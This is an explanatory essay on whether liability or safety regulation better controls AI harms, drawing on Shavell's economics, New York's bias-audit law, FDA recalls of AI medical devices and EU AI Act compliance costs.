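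Lawsuits and safety rules can both make a company take more care. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well for risks that the company understands better than the government does, because it lets the company choose its own precautions. The maker of the triage tool knows its software better than any ministry does. But neither may know the risk of a new model until someone tests it. A regulator also needs to know less to require testing than to write a detailed safety rule. It has to know that missed heart attacks are worth looking for, but not how many the tool will miss.

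The chance of a lawsuit is low for many AI harms. If the hiring program wrongly rejects 10,000 people and each loses €2,000, the total loss is €20 million. If 20 of them sue and win, the developer pays €40,000. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a court could in theory correct for this by dividing the damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay. Each winner would then receive €1 million for a €2,000 loss, which no court is likely to award. A class action can combine small claims, but someone has to discover the pattern of harm first.

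Liability costs nothing to administer until someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check safe systems as well as dangerous ones. But each liability case is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Regulation is therefore better value when serious harm is fairly common among the systems it covers, which is a reason to limit the duties to high-risk uses.

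Regulation has an advantage over liability when the possible harm is so large that a company couldn't pay for it. Other considerations favour liability, so it makes sense to use both. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that this is generally better than using either alone. Under liability alone, a company that expects to escape lawsuits takes too little care, but a legal minimum still applies to it. A regulator that sets one standard for everyone cannot tell which companies are unusually risky, but liability gives those companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

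### Firms that cannot pay

A developer with $5 billion in assets can't lose more than that, even if it causes $200 billion of harm, so strict liability gives it too little reason to pay for precautions.

Let x be a developer's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, h the harm and A the developer's assets. The public interest is to minimise x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, a developer that cannot pay for the full harm minimises x + p(x)A instead. The smaller its assets are compared with the harm, the less care it takes.

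Once the damage exceeds a developer's assets, a larger disaster costs the developer nothing more. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One creates a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but creates a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release.

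A disaster can also make the next one more likely. While the victims' lawsuits are pending, a developer that expects to lose everything may take bigger risks in the hope of a profit large enough to save it. If the gamble fails, its owners are no worse off. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying with companies already racing to build superhuman AI.

Shavell lists several remedies, including minimum-asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal liability. A minimum-asset requirement could work well for driverless taxis, because a company can set aside enough money to cover losses from crashes. It would not help with trillion-dollar losses, because no developer could hold enough assets to cover them. For harm on that scale, the law has to require precautions in advance.

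### How much of an activity goes on

Liability can also affect how much of a risky activity people do, a point Shavell developed in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a company spends £2 on running each scan through its program with due care, the program still causes an average of £3 of harm per scan, and a clinic will pay £4 for each reading. Under negligence law, a careful company owes the patients nothing, so it profits from every scan even though each one leaves society £1 worse off. Under strict liability, the company would have to cover £5 per scan, so it would not sell the service for £4.

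Precautionary duties mostly share this limitation of negligence. Once a developer has tested its system and set up monitoring, it can sell to as many customers as it likes. The cost of testing barely rises with the number of users, so it does little to limit use.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil considers this a serious gap for advanced AI. Some dangerous behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science, and Weil argues that a court cannot blame a developer for omitting a precaution that does not exist. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. In a 1951 English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk. Pennsylvania's highest court accepted in 2014 that a drug company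 breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

Ramakrishnan's reply is convincing about the decision to release a dangerous model, but less convincing about how widely a model is used. A court is unlikely to call a developer careless because its well-tested program has 20 million users instead of 10 million, although the program may do twice the harm. Strict liability would discourage that growth, but it would also discourage useful growth if, as Ramakrishnan argues, much of a general model's benefit goes to people who do not pay the developer for it.

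### New York's bias-audit law

The longest-running legal duty to check commercial AI for bias is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports an early check on the law. Acting as job seekers, 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

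This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have posted the audit where the students could not find it. An employer could also decide that the law did not apply to its tool, since the law covers a program only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it, or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful or a breach.

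An employer with a biased tool also has a good reason not to publish its results. As the researchers read the law, fines for a continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Nearly all the published selection ratios were above the four-fifths guideline, even though the law sets no minimum ratio. Employers with worse results may have kept them private.

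The published ratios may also be higher than the true ones. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. These included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Most of the audits reported no breach of the guideline, but many tools could have breached it once the researchers allowed for applicants whose race or sex was missing. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.85, and another 100 applicants don't state their sex. If 20 of the 50 men and 4 of the 50 women among them advance, the true ratio is 0.63.

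The New York State Comptroller then examined how the city enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In the December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors found 17 potential breaches among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

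These studies counted documents rather than hiring decisions, and none compared hiring before and after the law, so they cannot show whether audited tools became fairer. They are good evidence that a duty to audit produces few audits when companies decide whether it applies to them and the regulator waits for complaints. Rejected applicants can hardly complain about a missing audit if they don't know the employer used a tool.

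The EU AI Act gives regulators more power to demand documents, but it has a similar weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* points out that providers can remove some systems from the high-risk category themselves. Regulators should check a sample of those decisions without waiting for a complaint.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices offer a way to compare tested and untested products. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA up to November 2024 with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6%), most commonly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the recalls were concentrated among devices without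 reported clinical validation (a test of how the device performs on patients or their data).

Many AI devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to existing products, often without a clinical trial. The timing of recalls suggests that more testing before sale would have caught some of the faults.

The study cannot show how many recalls mandatory validation would prevent, because companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways that a required trial might not change. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that monitors its device closely will find more faults and recall it more often than one that does not. In the study, publicly traded companies accounted for about half the devices but more than 90% of the recalls, which could mean that their products were worse, were used on more patients or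 were better monitored. A more convincing study would compare similar devices just above and below a threshold for mandatory trials, and count misdiagnosed patients instead of recalls.

### Evidence from medicine and workplaces

One of the best-designed studies of how liability affects doctors is *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber. It relies on an unusual American military rule that barred active-duty personnel from suing over careless treatment at military hospitals. Their families could sue over treatment at the same hospitals, and anyone treated at a civilian hospital could sue. When the military closed some of its hospitals, many patients had to move to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. This let the researchers separate the effect of the right to sue from other differences between patients and hospitals.

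A study of military hospitals estimated that they spent about 5% less on inpatients who could not sue, and found no measurable harm to those patients. The threat of a lawsuit apparently led doctors to do more, without making patients healthier. The study could have missed small effects on rare outcomes such as death. It may also understate the effect of liability elsewhere, because patients of military doctors sue the government rather than the doctor.

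The standard of care the law sets for doctors may matter more than whether patients can sue. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), Frakes and Anupam Jena studied American states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national standards. Their results suggest that care improved where the new standards were stricter. They found no sign that care got worse where states capped damages. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that patient safety gradually declined in five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005.

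These findings give some support to requiring specific precautions, such as testing a tool separately on women, rather than relying on a general threat of damages. They apply only loosely to AI, because a doctor makes thousands of separate decisions, usually with insurance that pays for mistakes, while a developer makes one design decision that affects every user. A developer may well respond more strongly to the threat of damages, because a single change can remove most of its liability.

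There is good evidence that inspections can prevent harm. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not inspected. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs. AI is harder to inspect than a factory because finding a biased model takes more data and time than spotting an unguarded saw. The study still suggests that a regulator should inspect some companies at random, which New York's city government did not do.

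### The incentive not to investigate

Liability can make companies less willing to look for danger. A test that reveals a fault may help a victim prove what caused the injury. It also proves that the developer knew about the fault, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive one of the main defects of tort law as a way of governing AI, because the public relies on developers to discover the risks of new models.

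Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a fault that will cause $50 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the fault, and repairing it would cost $15 million. Testing, and repairing if necessary, costs $4 million on average and prevents $10 million of harm. But if victims can prove their case only one time in five without the test results, a developer that never tests can expect to pay $2 million in damages.

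Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the victim still has to prove causation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that an attacker used the model. If it publishes the weights, victims will find it much harder to trace an attack to that model, so the developer has a reason to choose the riskier release.

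Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages when a developer injures someone and has not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. If the law tripled the damages in the example, a developer that did not test could expect to pay $6 million, so testing would be cheaper. Ramakrishnan also proposes penalising a developer after a catastrophe if it had left out a precaution that a comparable company used. Both remedies still depend on a successful lawsuit, and Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate before anyone is hurt. In 2024 Ramakrishnan had instead argued for relying on tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

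When the law requires testing, a developer can no longer decline to look for problems, but it can still choose an easy test. The law therefore has to specify what to look for, and someone other than the developer has to check the testing.

Protected reporting makes it safer for people to disclose mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system that removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar scheme could collect reports of near misses from AI engineers, but companies could use it to hide evidence from victims. An American law of 2005 on hospital errors addresses this risk by keeping a hospital's analysis of an error out of court while leaving the patient's medical records available.

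A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered one for New York's audits, so an employer that published a bad result gave rejected applicants evidence to use against it. American lenders already have a limited safe harbour, which keeps the results of some voluntary discrimination tests confidential if the lender corrects the problems it finds. But it excludes results that the lender could work out from its existing loan files, so it would not cover most tests of a lending model on past applicants, which are the tests lenders most need to run.

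The most sensible combination is to require the important tests, send the results to a regulator, and protect developers from punitive damages for having found a fault if they promptly repair it. Victims should keep their right to compensation. Complete immunity would go too far, because a developer could learn from testing that its product was dangerous and still sell it without liability.

Lawsuits can also reveal risks. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers' investigations had helped start car recalls. But lawyers usually begin work after an injury, so their discoveries mostly protect later customers.

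### What the duties cost

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the 2026 amendments mostly cosmetic because they gave companies more time without fixing those problems.

Official estimates of compliance costs vary. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put them at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems. For a company without a quality management system, a study for the Commission estimated a further €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it, though one quality management system can cover several products.

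*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029, but that figure is for a package of changes that also covers privacy, cookies and data, so it is not an estimate of what the AI Act's duties cost.

These figures leave out the harm that the duties might prevent. In the hiring example, each wrongful rejection costs the applicant €2,000, so €40,400 of compliance would break even by preventing about 20 of the 10,000 wrongful rejections. With a new quality management system at the top of the range, the first-year cost would be about €440,000, and the duties would have to prevent about 220. These calculations overstate the benefit to society, because someone else gets each job and society loses less than the rejected applicant does. For the triage tool, €40,400 would be worth spending if it gave about an 8% chance of preventing one heart injury that costs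 €500,000.

A small hiring program that screens 2,000 people with the same error rate would wrongly reject ten of them, at a total cost of €20,000. Compliance would cost €40,400, so it would not be worthwhile even if it prevented every error. The objection that the duties cost too much is therefore strong for small, low-stakes systems and weak for widely used ones.

The AI Act does not make this distinction well. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that some of the Act's main provisions overregulate in certain areas and underregulate in others. For example, the high-risk list includes AI that evaluates what students have learned, whether in a weekly vocabulary quiz or a final exam. Providers can claim an exemption for some minor tasks, but a better rule would also scale testing to the number of people affected and how badly an error could hurt them.

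The direct costs also exclude the loss from useful products that are delayed or never released. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that loss for AI, and it could exceed the cost of the paperwork. But while the duties are postponed, any harm they would have prevented continues.

### Harms that escape all three duties

Some harm will remain even if every company tests, monitors and corrects as the law requires. Teichmann calls this residual harm in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. Some of it remains because preventing the last few errors would cost more than it saved. Other harms remain because the duties require companies to check for the wrong thing.

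Developers test and monitor a particular system to find its errors, but some harms involve no error. Suppose students who use chatbots for most of their essays gradually become worse at writing. Each essay may be accurate and exactly what the student asked for, so the developer has no fault to correct. If the effect is small and several companies' products contribute to it, no developer's own data will show it clearly. Finding such a harm requires independent research on the whole population, such as comparing schools that introduced chatbots at different times. To reduce it, schools may need to change how they set work.

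Any test a developer can afford may miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in a million uses would probably not appear in a test of 3,000 cases, but it would occur about ten times in 10 million uses. If those uses were spread across many hospitals, each hospital might see the fault once and dismiss it as bad luck. A regulator that receives reports of all ten incidents may recognise the pattern. Tech Policy Press argues that incident reporting could reveal harms that earlier risk management missed, and warns against weakening it. But reporting cannot protect the first people harmed, because nobody knows about the fault until they are hurt.

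Waiting to count failures after release is tolerable when the first failure is small, but not when it could kill thousands of people, as might happen if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Monitoring would then come too late, and updating the model would not take the weapon away. Developers therefore have to test before release whether the model has the dangerous ability and whether its safeguards withstand expert attack. If a developer can't produce good evidence that the safeguards hold, the only duty that would prevent the harm is a duty not to release the model.
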